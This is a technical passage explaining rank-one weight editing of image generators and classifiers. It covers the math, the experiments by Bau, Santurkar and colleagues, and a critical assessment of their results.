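This keeps only the part of each row that points along d. In the linear example, one full gradient step adds (0.5, 0.5) and reaches the target of 5. Projecting it onto d = (0.25, 1) leaves about (0.15, 0.59), and the output falls to 4.74. The next step and projection close about 74% of the remaining gap, and repeating them converges to (0.2, 0.8), the constrained update.

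For the church and face generators, the researchers ran 2,001 steps of Adam, a common form of gradient descent, and projected after every tenth step and once more at the end. The weights could leave the allowed set between projections. The researchers compared this with adjusting Λ directly on 10,000 images per edit. They measured success as the share of faces that a classifier judged to be smiling, or the share of dome pixels that turned into the new object. They measured unwanted change outside the edited area with LPIPS, a learned score of how different two images look, where 0 means identical.

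| Edit | Success, projected steps | Success, direct search for Λ | Unwanted change, projected steps | Unwanted change, direct search for Λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add smiles (78% smiled before) | 84% | 87% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Domes to spires | 92% | 80% | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Domes to trees | 49% | 59% | 0.03 | 0.13 |

Projected steps caused much less unwanted change in all three edits, though the direct search was more successful in two. Both methods end with a change in the allowed directions, so the difference must come from how the search moves and where it stops, which the proof for linear layers doesn't address. The evidence that the restriction itself helps in a real generator is also experimental. Training the same layer without restricting the direction raised unwanted change to between 0.29 and 0.45.

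In one experiment, "Rewriting a Deep Generative Model" found the direction by optimization, without fixing it in advance or using a key or C. To reverse the way a kitchen generator links windows to reflections, it optimized all the weights of a layer and reduced the change to its largest rank-one part every ten steps.

### Several keys at once

A copied object usually covers more than one location of the feature map, so an edit may have to set several keys together. Put the keys side by side as the columns of K*, and their new values as the columns of V*. Each key contributes a direction, and these form the columns of D = C⁻¹K*. The update becomes

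W = W₀ + ΛDᵀ

where Λ now has one column per key. For a linear layer, Gupta and colleagues derive the exact solution:

Λ = (V* − W₀K*)(K*ᵀC⁻¹K*)⁻¹

With one key, this reduces to the earlier formula. With several, the denominator becomes a small matrix, which is invertible if the new keys are linearly independent. Gupta and colleagues found that this matrix is often nearly singular, which makes the computation unstable. They added 0.1 to each diagonal entry to stabilize it, but the update then no longer produces the new values exactly.

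The worked example shows why similar keys cause trouble. Suppose the user selects two nearly identical places, with keys (1, 1) and (1, 1.1), and wants 5 for both. The layer currently returns 4 and 4.3. The only weights that return 5 for both keys are (5, 0), which change the stored output for (2, 0) from 2 to 10 and the one for (0, 1) from 3 to 0. The total squared change is 73, compared with 0.8 for a single key. Because the two keys differ slightly, the edit can change the weights along a second direction, and it needs a large change to match both targets exactly.

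### Reducing many examples to a few directions

Bau and colleagues avoid this by keeping only the main directions that the selected keys have in common. They treat this as a compression problem and choose the directions that lose the least information about the user's selection. Unusual keys carry more information, so they need a model of ordinary keys, which they assume follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero with covariance C. A key's information content is then ½kᵀC⁻¹k plus a constant. The term kᵀC⁻¹k is the same score that explains why editing a rare key disturbs the outputs for other keys less.

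The reduction takes three steps:

1. Whiten each selected key by multiplying it by Z = C^(−1/2), so that its squared length equals its score.
2. Add up the products of each whitened key with its own transpose, and find the eigenvectors of the resulting matrix. These are the perpendicular directions that account for the most squared length, in order. Keep the top S of them as the columns of Q.
3. Return to the original coordinates with D = ZQ.

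With a single selected key, this recovers d = C⁻¹k*, up to scale, because whitening multiplies by C^(−1/2) and returning to the original coordinates multiplies by it again.

In the example with two similar keys, whitening halves the first coordinate, which gives (0.5, 1) and (0.5, 1.1). The top eigenvector of the sum of their outer products is proportional to (0.48, 1), which becomes about (0.24, 1) in the original coordinates. If the weights may change only along this direction, the weights that best fit the two targets are (1.16, 3.65). The layer then returns 4.81 and 5.18 for the two keys. It misses each target by less than 0.2, and the squared change to the stored outputs falls from 73 to 0.53.

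The user decides how many directions to keep. Bau and colleagues used one for most of their edits, including the horses' hats. They used three to remove glasses from faces and ten to turn domes into spires. A higher rank can fit a more complicated change, but it leaves fewer directions in which the layer's behaviour stays exactly the same.

In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) describe a slightly different method for image classifiers. They take the top eigenvector of the unwhitened selected keys, then multiply it by C⁻¹. The two methods give the same direction for one key, but can give completely different directions for several. With C as in the example and the selected keys (4, 0) and (0, 3), the top eigenvector of the unwhitened keys lies along the first direction, because 4 is greater than 3. Whitening turns the keys into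 (2, 0) and (0, 3), so the top eigenvector lies along the second. Without whitening, a direction can be chosen because all keys are large there, even if it does little to distinguish the places the user selected.

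## Specifying a new rule for a generator, and what the edits did

The update needs a key, a new value and a direction, which are long lists of numbers that nobody could write by hand. Bau and colleagues built an interface that derives them from generated pictures in three steps, called copy, paste and context. The edit that put hats on horses shows what each step supplies.

### From selected regions to a weight change

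To copy, the user browses generated pictures, finds a rider in a helmet and paints over the helmet. The software shrinks the painted region to the grid of the layer being edited and records the layer's output vectors there as the new values, V*. Since these vectors come from the network's own computation, the user can only copy things the generator already draws. The horse generator can supply a hat because it draws riders as well as horses.

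To paste, the user drags the helmet onto a horse's head in another picture. The software reads the vectors that enter the layer at that spot, which are the keys, K*. The goal of the edit is to make the layer return V* for these keys.

The keys for one horse's head also depend on the horse's colour, its pose and the background, so a direction computed from them alone could make the hat depend on those details. In the context step, the user therefore marks the heads of four more horses. The software collects the keys in the marked regions and uses the whitening method from the previous section to find the single direction that best captures them.

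The context regions determine d, and the copied and pasted regions determine only Λ. Marking different context regions would therefore put the same hat in those places, and copying a different object would put that object on the same heads.

The last quantity the edit needs is C, a record of which directions the layer ordinarily uses. The published code estimates C from 1,000 generated pictures, according to its instructions as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. The code saves an edit as a small file of selected regions so that another person can repeat it exactly. Bau and colleagues used such files to compare identical edits in different settings.

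Similar selections lengthened horses' tails, removed earrings from faces and replaced the main windows of churches with blank wall. One edit, which needed ten directions instead of one, removed the trees in front of buildings, but the generator could still draw trees beside them.

*CreativeGAN* (Rashad, Ahmed and Nobari, 2021) applied the method to a StyleGAN2 generator of bicycle designs and automated the copy step, so a person doesn't have to choose the object. The software uses the features of an already trained classifier to compare each generated bicycle with its nearest neighbours in the training data, and treats a large distance as a sign of novelty. It then scores single pixels in the same way to find the unusual region, and a segmentation network identifies which part of the bicycle this is. Rewriting the generator makes that part, which it had produced only rarely, common in its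 other designs. The paper demonstrated this with an unusual frame and an unusual handlebar.

### Smiles, spires and trees

Bau and colleagues measured the same three edits they used to compare projected steps with the direct search for Λ. One edit replaced closed lips with an open-mouthed smile in the face generator. The other two replaced domes in the church generator, one with spires and one with trees.

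The measures were also the same. To compute LPIPS, the score for unwanted change, the researchers masked the mouth or the dome, passed the edited and unedited versions of each picture through a trained image classifier, and compared the activations.

They tested rewriting against several alternatives, each of which started from the same saved edits:

- They searched for Λ directly, without projected gradient steps.
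- They computed the direction from a single image instead of several context regions.
- They trained one layer without restricting the direction.
- They fine-tuned all the weights.
- They copied pixels with *Neural Best-Buddies*, a program that finds matching points in two pictures. It leaves the generator alone and warps the new object onto each output separately, with or without blending the edges.

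| Method | Smiling faces | Change elsewhere | Domes to spires | Change elsewhere | Domes to trees | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited generator | 78.4% | – | – | – | – | – |
| Rewriting | 84.4% | 0.04 | 92.0% | 0.02 | 48.7% | 0.03 |
| Direct search for Λ | 87.4% | 0.14 | 80.0% | 0.10 | 59.4% | 0.13 |
| Direction from one image | 82.1% | 0.05 | 90.1% | 0.04 | 39.7% | 0.03 |
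| One layer, any direction | 90.9% | 0.30 | 80.7% | 0.29 | 41.3% | 0.45 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 85.8% | 0.40 | 41.2% | 0.36 | 10.2% | 0.31 |
| Copying pixels | 94.8% | 0.32 | 70.0% | 0.08 | 46.4% | 0.09 |
| Copying pixels, blended | 93.5% | 0.32 | 69.6% | 0.08 | 31.2% | 0.09 |

Rewriting made fewer faces smile than every alternative except the one-image direction, and copying pixels reached almost 95%. The methods that made more faces smile also changed the rest of the face 3.5 to 10 times as much as rewriting did. Fine-tuning all weights gained 1.4 percentage points over rewriting but changed the rest of the face ten times as much.

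The smile figures are hard to interpret because 78.4% of the faces were already smiling, and the edit added only six percentage points. The edit was also meant to produce a particular kind of smile. A face that went from a closed-lip smile to an open-mouthed one probably counted as smiling both times, so the measure may miss much of what the edit did.

The methods differed more clearly on the church edits. When the target was a spire, rewriting turned 92.0% of dome pixels into something else, compared with 41.2% for fine-tuning all weights. When the target was a tree, the figures were 48.7% and 10.2%. Only the direct search for Λ produced more trees than rewriting, but it also caused the unwanted changes already noted.

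The spire edit used ten directions, so its result overstates what a single key-value pair can do. The tree edit used one direction and left about half of the dome area unconverted. The measure also favors the spire edit because, according to the paper's appendix, it counts dome pixels that the segmentation network later labels as buildings or trees. A dome that became a plain wall could therefore have counted as a success.

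Marking several context regions helped most on trees. The direction computed from one image converted 39.7% of dome pixels, nine percentage points fewer than the direction computed from several, and both caused the same low level of unwanted change. On smiles and spires, the difference was about two points.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, also judged how realistic the results looked. For each comparison, they made 1,000 choices between a rewritten picture and another version of the same picture. They preferred the original, unedited face to the rewritten one 50.9% of the time, which is about what chance would give. They preferred the fine-tuned face to the rewritten one only 8.7% of the time, and the pixel-copied face less than 10% of the time.

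Spires looked less natural. Workers chose the original church over the rewritten one 63.8% of the time, and they slightly preferred the direct search's images (53.7%), although it turned fewer domes into spires. The test left out the trees because a tree growing from a tower isn't meant to look real.

### How much the fine-tuning comparison can tell

The experiments don't rule out that fine-tuning would do as well with more data. The fine-tuned networks learned from the same few edited examples as the rewritten ones, and Bau and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning on thousands of photographs of spired churches.

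The fine-tuning baseline was also simple. It ran for 2,001 steps at a single learning rate, and as the paper describes it, the training objective contained only the term that fits the new examples. The paper defines a second term that penalises changes to ordinary pictures, but the formula it cites for the baseline doesn't include it. A version with the penalty might have disturbed the churches and faces much less.

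Training one layer without restricting the direction is a fairer test of the idea behind rewriting, because only the restriction differs and the layer and target features stay the same. With the restriction, the spire edit converted 92.0% of dome pixels instead of 80.7%, and the tree edit converted 48.7% instead of 41.3%. The unwanted change was about 15 times smaller in both cases. For these church edits, using a direction computed from context regions clearly helped when examples were scarce.

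### Removing watermarks

Some of the church training photographs had stock-photo watermarks, and the generator learned to draw similar text. In 1,000 generated pictures, Bau and colleagues counted 64 visible watermarks in the middle and 26 at the bottom. Removing them tests whether an edit is specific, because the text lies over buildings that should not change.

They compared rewriting with the unit-switching method of *GAN Dissection*. For that method, they marked the text in ten generated pictures and ranked the layer's units by how strongly each one responded in the marked areas, relative to its usual variation. They then set the top 30 or 60 units to zero.

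For rewriting, the researchers used the same ten pictures as context, which gave one direction. The goal was a single picture from which the competing method, zeroing 30 units, had cleanly removed the watermark.

| Method | Marks in the middle | Marks at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited generator | 64 | 26 |
| Zeroing 30 units | 0 | 6 |
| Zeroing 60 units | 0 | 4 |
| Rewriting, one direction | 0 | 0 |

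Zeroing 60 units also began to distort the buildings. The rewritten generator drew no visible text and left the rest of the picture mostly unchanged. No marks appeared in 1,000 pictures, but their true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

The change in one direction removed more text and did less damage than switching off 30 units, probably because d singles out the combination of channels that marks the text, while switching units off is less precise. Bau and colleagues had reason to expect a worse result, since switching off 30 units is a change in 30 directions, which a change in one direction should only loosely approximate.

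### Reversing the link between windows and reflections

The edits so far replace what the generator draws in a certain kind of place, and could all be described as swapping one pattern for another, such as a helmet for bare ears or a spire for a dome. The last experiment instead changed a relationship between two distant parts of a picture.

Bau and colleagues used a Progressive GAN that generates images of kitchens. When they switched on its window units to add a window to a wall, the network also added a reflection to a shiny tabletop. Removing the window dimmed the table. They wanted to reverse this link, so that a window would make the table darker.

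They generated 15 kitchens, each with and without windows. A user marked the regions far from the window where the reflected light differed between the two versions. The researchers then trained one layer, limiting the weight change to a single direction, to reverse the lighting in those regions, so that the table would be dim in the kitchen with windows and bright in the one without. They repeated the procedure for each layer and kept the one that fitted best, layer 6 of 15.

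After a change to one layer in one direction, adding windows reduced the reflections and removing windows increased them, as intended.

The linear case shows how one direction can be enough. Call the key at the tabletop k₁ when the kitchen has a window and k₀ when it doesn't. The layer returns a bright patch b for k₁ and a dim patch m for k₀. To swap them, the weight change has to satisfy

ΔW k₁ = m − b and ΔW k₀ = b − m

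The two right-hand sides are the same vector with opposite signs. A rank-one change Λdᵀ meets both conditions if Λ = m − b, dᵀk₁ = 1 and dᵀk₀ = −1. The direction d then acts as a window detector, giving a positive number when there is a window and a negative one when there isn't. This works only if information about the window has already reached the key at the tabletop, some distance away. Earlier convolutions can carry it there, because each one mixes neighbouring locations.

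This reversal is the strongest sign in the 2020 experiments that an edit changed a rule and not just a pattern. An edit that only taught the layer to draw dim tables would have removed the reflections in both versions of a kitchen. To reverse the link, the network must still detect the window and respond in the opposite way. Antonio Torralba, the senior author, told MIT News that associations learned from data could be "not only located but reversed".

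The experiment is weaker evidence for the view of a layer as a memory, because the direction came from optimization and not from a key and C. A layer with hundreds of input channels can easily fit the 15 pairs, so the real test is whether the reversal holds in other kitchens. The paper shows example pictures but doesn't report how often it holds. In both training and the demonstration, the researchers added and removed windows by switching the same kind of units on and off, so the experiment doesn't show how the edited network treats windows it draws on its own.

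### Edits that failed or worked in part

An edit to remove glasses from faces worked on frames of many shapes, but some faces kept only the side arms of the glasses, and others kept the distortion that lenses cause in the face behind them. The arms may have remained because the keys beside the ears differ from the keys around the eyes, so an update aimed at the eyes has little effect there.

MIT News reported that other edits had no effect and that some rules appeared "edit-proof." Bau's slides include the difficult case of putting doors in the sky, where the context is a patch of sky over a rooftop and the goal is a door. The edit changes what one layer returns for the sky, but later layers keep their old weights and may suppress the new door, just as they suppressed the door units that *GAN Dissection* switched on in the sky.

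Neither the paper nor the slides report how many edits the group tried, so the measured edits (three replacements, the watermarks and the reflections) don't show how often a new edit would succeed.

### Changing shapes instead of copying objects

Copying and pasting can't make a cat's ears longer, because there is no object to copy. Some members of the same group worked on this problem over the next two years. In *Sketch Your Own GAN*, Wang, Bau and Zhu (2021) adjusted a generator's weights until its outputs matched the shapes and poses in one or a few hand-drawn sketches supplied by a user, while colour, texture and background stayed largely the same.

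Wang, Bau and Zhu (2022), in *Rewriting Geometric Rules of a GAN*, asked for something closer to the original interface. The user drags control points on five to ten generated pictures, for example to stretch a cat's face into a rabbit's, and the software warps each picture accordingly. It then trains the generator so that each random vector z that produced an original picture now produces its warped version:

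minimize the average over examples of LPIPS(G(z; θ′), T(G(z; θ)))

Here G is the generator, θ and θ′ are its old and new weights, and T is the user's warp.

A network can memorise ten pictures, so the researchers generated variations of each one. In the StyleGAN family, the early layers mostly control shape and the later ones colour and texture. The software keeps the settings of the early layers and draws new random ones for the later layers, which produces the same cat with a different coat. The user's warp still fits the new picture, so each example can provide an unlimited number of training pictures.

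The weight change again has a low rank. Wang and colleagues write the new weights of one layer as W + UV, where U has 50 columns and V has 50 rows. Training finds both matrices without using a key or C. The method keeps the 2020 idea that a small change to one layer can hold an edit, but not the derivation of the direction. Storing the change takes about 0.6 megabytes, compared with 60 for the full set of weights. Training takes 20 to 40 minutes, compared with eight seconds for a copied hat.

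The researchers tested eight warps on generators of cats, horses and houses, with ten edited pictures for training and five others held out. They measured the LPIPS distance between the new generator's output and the user's own warp of the held-out pictures. In this table, the first number is the distance inside the edited region and the second is the distance outside it. Lower is better for both.

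| Method | Cats | Horses | Houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 rewriting, one direction | 0.53 / 0.10 | 0.52 / 0.06 | 0.61 / 0.16 |
| 2020 rewriting, 50 directions | 0.53 / 0.11 | 0.51 / 0.06 | 0.58 / 0.20 |
| 2022 method, one layer, rank 50 | 0.30 / 0.08 | 0.30 / 0.05 | 0.37 / 0.11 |
| 2022 method, all weights | 0.28 / 0.07 | 0.25 / 0.06 | 0.36 / 0.11 |
| Warp transfer by point matching | 0.24 / 0.06 | 0.41 / 0.07 | 0.47 / 0.19 |

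The 2020 method didn't change the shapes, even with 50 directions. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its training objective, which they describe as specialised for copying and pasting. The new method needs many more directions to change shapes than it takes to add a hat. With 1 or 5 directions, the cats' ears didn't change sharply, but 50 gave a good result for all three generators.

The last row uses a separate network that matches points between images and transfers the user's warp from the training examples to each new image. It did best on cats, whose outlines are all similar, and worse on horses and houses, where size and layout vary more. Like pixel copying in 2020, it has to process every new image, while an edited generator draws the new shape directly.

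With the extra coats and textures, fine-tuning all the weights matched the user's warps slightly better than the restricted change on all three generators, and changed the rest of the picture by a similar amount. Without them, it did worse than the restricted change with the same ten examples. For houses, the distance in the edited region was 0.50 for all weights and 0.39 for one layer at rank 50. Either restricting the weights or varying the examples can therefore protect against memorising a few examples. Wang and colleagues still preferred the restricted version for its small size. The comparison covers only changes of shape, and none of these papers repeated the dome and smile tests with augmented fine-tuning.

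Small changes to the same starting weights can also be added together. Bau's slides show a church generator after three edits in a row, which removed the watermarks, added people and turned tower tops into trees. Wang and colleagues turned this into an interface with a slider for each edit. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights after two separate edits, the combined generator is

θ + α₁(θ₁ − θ) + α₂(θ₂ − θ)

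where α₁ and α₂ are the slider positions. One combination gives cats that have both the new face shape and the new eyes, and moving a slider changes the shape smoothly. The paper shows this in pictures and doesn't measure how much the edits interfere with each other.

The failures show how much the original training constrains a shape edit. The researchers tried to bend houses' windows into hourglasses, but only a few windows changed, perhaps because windows vary so much in style. A star sticker on cats' foreheads appeared in the right place but came out blurry. When they warped only the left ear in all ten examples, the edited generator couldn't produce the lopsided cats. When they also hid the right half of every picture during training, so that the network had no examples of right ears, the edited generator changed both ears.

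## Rewriting the rules of an image classifier

A classifier's labels are either right or wrong, so researchers can score an edit by counting mistakes, without asking people to judge pictures. In 2021, Santurkar and colleagues, an MIT group that included Bau and Torralba, adapted parts of the code for rewriting generators to work on classifiers. They scored the constrained update on many more edits than researchers had measured in the generator papers.

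Santurkar and colleagues wanted to correct mistakes caused by rules that work on the training pictures but fail elsewhere. Most photographs of cows also show grass, so a classifier may come to rely on grass and mislabel a cow on a beach. Fine-tuning would need photographs of cows on beaches. They objected that such photographs are hard to find and specify the desired rule only indirectly. For example, someone who fine-tunes a classifier on cars with wooden wheels can't tell in advance whether it will then recognise scooters with wooden wheels.

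### Turning a pair of pictures into an edit

An exemplar for a classifier is a pair: an ordinary picture x and a copy x′ with one thing altered. In the group's running example, x shows a car and x′ shows the same car with a wooden wheel. A person can alter the wheel by hand, or a program can do it. The edit then takes four steps:

1. Mark the wheel, and shrink the marked region to the grid of the chosen layer.
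2. Run the altered picture as far as that layer, and record the feature vectors that enter it at the wheel. These are the keys.
3. Run the original picture through the layer, and record the vectors that leave it at the same locations. These are the values.
4. Apply the rank-one update, so that the layer returns the recorded values for the recorded keys.

After the edit, the layer's output for a wooden wheel is close to its output for an ordinary one. The later layers keep their weights and process the wooden wheel as they would any other wheel.

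In the generator, the edit assigned a new value, the hat, to a familiar key, the horse's head. In the classifier, the wooden wheel is an unfamiliar key, and the edit assigns it the value that the network already produces for ordinary wheels. The classifier must therefore handle ordinary wheels well before the edit. *Rewriting the Rules of a Classifier*, an MIT master's thesis on the same technique, explains that the method needs so few new pictures because it reuses concepts already in the network.

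The target is the network's own output for the original picture, so the calculation uses no class label. Fine-tuning instead uses the altered picture and its label, "car". Any weight change that makes "car" more likely reduces the error, including one that makes "car" more likely for every picture, whatever its wheels are made of.

The label-free target doesn't guarantee that an edit will carry over to other vehicles. In a late layer, the feature vector at the wheel also reflects much of the car around it, so an edit could teach the network only about wooden wheels on cars. Most of the group's experiments therefore test whether edits carry over.

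Besides the single pair, the method uses the keys of the entire ordinary test set to compute the second-moment matrix C. For ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, that set has 50,000 pictures, which need no labels for this purpose. An edit took a little more than a minute.

### Layers with a bypass

The group worked with two designs of classifier. One of them, VGG16, is a plain chain of layers. The other, ResNet, consists of residual blocks, each of which adds the output of a few layers to the block's own input:

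output = x + F(x)

Here x is the array that enters the block, and F is the computation of the layers inside it. The path that carries x around those layers is called a skip connection. Bau and colleagues had not edited networks of this kind.

A skip connection weakens any edit inside the block because the block's input bypasses the edited layers and is added to their output. In one channel, for example, the skip connection might carry 1.5 for an ordinary wheel and the layers add 0.5, so the block returns 2. For a wooden wheel, the skip connection carries 3 and the layers add 1, so the block returns 4. If an edit made the layers treat both wheels alike, they would add 0.5 for the wooden wheel, but the block would still return 3.5 instead of 2.

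Santurkar and colleagues therefore edited only the last convolution in a block and counted the skip connection as part of that layer's output, so that the target applies to the sum. In the example, the edited layer has to return −1 for the wooden wheel, which brings the total to 2. An earlier convolution in the block can't be adjusted as directly, because its output passes through more layers before it is added to the skip connection.

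### Vehicles on snow

The first test was whether one edit could help VGG16, trained on ImageNet, recognise vehicles on snowy roads. The group took an ImageNet picture of a police van, marked the road by hand, and replaced it with a snow texture from Flickr. The keys for the edit came from the snow and the values from the original road.

They then searched Flickr for real photographs of seven other things on snow: racing cars, army tanks, fire trucks, car wheels, traffic lights, school buses and motor scooters. They kept about 20 pictures of each, except for traffic lights, of which they found nine. Police vans were not among the seven classes, so any gain had to come from how the network handled snow, not from better recognition of police vans.

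The edit raised accuracy consistently across the classes. Fine-tuning on the same exemplar did not improve accuracy, whether the group trained only the edited layer (local) or also every layer after it (global). The published bar chart shows accuracy for each class without printed values, so it doesn't give the exact size of the gain. The bars are also coarse, since one photograph out of 20 moves a bar by five percentage points and one traffic light out of nine moves it by eleven.

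Before the edit, the classifier labelled one motor scooter as a snowmobile, and a car wheel and a traffic light as snowplows. The edit corrected these labels, apparently by removing snow as evidence for things that people photograph in snow.

The edit might also have stopped the classifier from using snow to recognize real snowplows and skis. To check, Santurkar and colleagues used a segmentation network to find the 246 ImageNet test pictures that contain snow. The classifier labelled 92.27% of them correctly before the edit and 91.05% after it, so its mistakes rose from 19 to 22.

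Those accuracies are far above the classifier's 73.7% on all of ImageNet, perhaps because snow narrows the choice to a few classes. If so, the small loss means the objects in most of these pictures are recognisable without help from the snow. But the group reported only an average over all pictures with snow, without separate figures for skis or snowplows, and three mistakes in one class would matter more than three spread over many.

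### A note that reads "iPod"

The second test concerned a rule that the classifier should not have had. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, learned from pictures paired with text, and it classifies a picture by finding the class name that fits it best. Gabriel Goh and colleagues had discovered that it labels various objects as iPods if someone sticks a paper label reading "iPod" on them.

Santurkar and colleagues reproduced this with a teapot, a mug, a flower pot, a roll of toilet paper, a vase and a wine bottle. They photographed each object three times with a smartphone: bare, with a handwritten "iPod" note, and with a blank piece of paper. CLIP labeled the objects correctly with the blank paper but incorrectly with the note, so the writing caused the error.

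To correct it, they made the layer treat the text as a blank patch. They tried two exemplars, the photograph of the teapot with its handwritten note and a randomly chosen ImageNet picture of a can opener with the word pasted on in type. For each, they covered the writing with white to make the original picture of the pair.

Either edit corrected all six photographs. The can opener gives the more convincing result, because it is not among the six objects and its text was typed, not handwritten. With the teapot exemplar, one of the six test pictures had also served for the edit. The labels after each method show what fine-tuning did instead:

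| Object with "iPod" note | Local fine-tuning | Global fine-tuning | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teapot | teapot | teapot | teapot |
| Mug | iPod | mug | mug |
| Flower pot | flower pot | flower pot | flower pot |
| Toilet paper | iPod | toilet paper | toilet paper |
| Vase | iPod | teapot | vase |
| Wine bottle | wine bottle | wine bottle | wine bottle |

Global fine-tuning corrected five of the six but made CLIP label the vase a teapot, the class it had trained on. It also made CLIP noticeably worse at recognising pictures of actual iPods, while the edit did not. The group suggests that fine-tuning may have worked partly by shifting the network's general preference from "iPod" towards "teapot", which would explain both faults.

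The test used only six photographs, all with the same written word, so it doesn't show whether a note with a different word would still cause the edited network to misclassify an image. It might, because the edit changes the output only for keys that resemble those of the written "iPod".

### Restyling whole collections of pictures

Collecting real photographs by hand limited both tests, so the group built a program that produces test cases from existing image collections. First, a segmentation network finds every region of a given kind, such as road, grass or wheel. Then a style-transfer network, which repaints one picture with the texture of another, changes the look of only that region, for example turning roads to gravel or snow and wheels to wood.

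They used two segmentation networks, one that detects 182 kinds of thing and one that detects 1,230, and chose eight styles: black and white, floral, fall colours, furry, graffiti, gravel, snow and wooden. Each style had three source textures. They used one for the exemplars and held back the other two to test whether, for example, an edit made with one wooden texture worked on other kinds of wood.

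The group kept only the combinations in which the concept appeared in at least 20% of the test pictures of at least three classes, and in which restyling it lowered accuracy on those pictures by at least 15%. They then removed by hand the cases in which the concept was the object itself, because a classifier can't be expected to tell a terrier from a poodle when every dog is painted over with fur or flowers.

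For each remaining pair of concept and style, they picked one class at random and took a few exemplars from it, usually three or ten. The score came from the other restyled pictures, counting only those that the classifier had labelled correctly before the restyling:

% errors corrected = 100 × (N_before − N_after) / N_before

N_before and N_after are the numbers of restyled pictures that the classifier gets wrong before and after the edit. If restyling causes 40 mistakes and 30 remain after the edit, the score is 25%. If there are 50 mistakes after the edit, the score is −25%, because the edit caused more mistakes than it corrected.

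An edit could score well while making the classifier worse at everything else, so the group considered only settings that lowered accuracy on the ordinary test set by no more than 0.25 percentage points. For ImageNet, that is about 125 of the 50,000 pictures. If no setting met the limit, they made no edit. Looser limits gave similar results.

Editing and fine-tuning both corrected many of the mistakes in the class that had supplied the exemplars, even with textures that neither had used. With three exemplars, editing also reduced errors in the other classes, often by more than 20 percentage points. Fine-tuning typically caused more errors in those classes than it corrected, and using more exemplars or allowing a larger loss of accuracy did not fix this. The results were similar for VGG16 and ResNet, and for classifiers trained on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of pictures of 365 kinds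 of scene.

One case from the paper's appendix shows what lies behind such a score. The program had replaced grass with snow, and the exemplars were pictures of English springer spaniels. The table gives the share of test pictures with each outcome:

| Method | Mistakes corrected | No change | New mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 3.12% | 85.63% | 11.25% |
| Editing | 32.89% | 59.87% | 7.24% |

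The edit restored the correct labels on pictures of things as unlike spaniels as a croquet ball and a megalith. The group printed two examples of corrections made by fine-tuning, and both were of other dogs, a Scotch terrier and a miniature schnauzer. But the edit also caused new mistakes on about one picture in 14. For example, it changed the label "worm fence" to "picket fence" and "unicycle" to "mountain bike".

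### How fair the comparison was

To choose the layer and the training settings, the group tried many combinations on 30% of the restyled pictures, including pictures from other classes, and tested the best one on the remaining 70%. Each result therefore relied on more labelled data than the three exemplars. Fine-tuning had the same advantage, so this doesn't explain why it did worse, but a person with only three exemplars would have to guess the settings. The snow and iPod tests come closer to that situation, because the group reused the settings from the synthetic study instead of searching again.

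As in the generator experiments, the fine-tuning had no term to preserve the network's behaviour on ordinary pictures. The comparison also changes two things at once, because editing both targets the network's own features instead of a label and restricts how the weights can change. The ablations, which remove or alter one part of a method at a time, separate their effects.

### Which parts of the method matter

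Removing the rank-one restriction while keeping the feature target made editing much less effective, both on the class that supplied the exemplars and on the other classes. The group concluded that the restriction keeps the network from overfitting to the few exemplars. Dropping the restriction also made the church edits worse.

The result supports restricting the edit to one direction. It is weaker evidence for the particular direction the memory formula gives, because the group did not test another of the same rank in its place. Their other ablations varied the number of exemplars, the layer, and the area of the image that the edit constrains.

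More exemplars generally made editing better on all classes. For fine-tuning, they helped only on the class that supplied them, and less regularly.

In VGG16, editing worked better in deeper layers, and the snow edit used the last of the 13 convolutional layers. In deeper layers, local fine-tuning also did better on the class it was tuned on, but worse on other classes. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) later found that rank-one edits work better in some layers than in others, and proposed choosing the layer separately for each kind of failure.

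Only a few layers lie between the last convolution and the label. An edit to that convolution might make the network process snow as road, as the group describes it, or it might only cancel the part of the signal that favors "snowplow" and "snowmobile". Both would produce the same corrected labels on the vehicle photographs. A test to distinguish them would need a task in which a road matters for some reason other than the absence of snow.

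In their most surprising ablation, Santurkar and colleagues compared constraining the layer's output only at the locations the user selected, as Bau and colleagues had done, with constraining it across the whole picture. In the second case, the output at every location of the altered picture had to match the output for the original. Constraining the whole picture worked better, and the group used it for both the snow and the iPod edits. The two pictures are the same outside the altered region, so the additional constraints require the outputs there to stay as they were. The group hypothesizes that this steadies the edit by preserving the old pairs.

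On the view of a layer as a memory, that is odd. The direction d = C⁻¹k* already minimises the disturbance to ordinary keys, so a further instruction to protect some of them should add little. The linear case shows what the instruction does. Suppose the direction is fixed, g is the change that the user wants at the selected key k*, and the keys kᵢ at the other locations should keep their outputs. The best fit to all of these demands is

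Λ = g (dᵀk*) / ((dᵀk*)² + Σᵢ (dᵀkᵢ)²)

Including the other locations makes Λ shorter but doesn't change its direction. Without them, the sum in the denominator disappears and Λ is g/(dᵀk*), which produces the target output exactly. In the earlier worked example, d was (0.25, 1), the selected key was (1, 1) and the user wanted the output to rise by 1. If the same picture has another location with the key (0, 1), Λ drops from 0.8 to 0.49. The selected output then rises by only 0.61, and the output at the other location rises by 0.49 instead of 0.8.

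So with a fixed direction in a linear layer, constraining the whole picture yields a weaker version of the same edit, which falls short of the new value. Real layers are not linear, so the full explanation may be different. Still, the finding fits better with the idea that an edit shifts the outputs for a broad family of similar keys part of the way towards a new value, and that the right size of the shift depends on what else the picture contains. It fits poorly with the idea that a rule is one entry in a table, which the best edit replaces exactly.

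The description of the ablation also leaves unclear whether the direction in this version comes from the snow or the wheel alone, or from the whole picture. As written, the update uses one set of locations to define both the targets and the direction. If that set grows to cover the whole picture, the direction comes from whatever dominates the picture's keys. The result would then be even harder to describe as overwriting one entry.

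### What a person has to decide

A person has to choose which concept to edit and what the classifier should treat it as, but the restyling program can help find candidates. When the group restyled the grass in ImageNet pictures, VGG16's accuracy fell by 25% on croquet balls and did not change on collies. The same test showed that the classifier depended on dresses to recognise grooms, on people to recognise tench (a fish that anglers like to pose with) and on roads to recognise racing cars.

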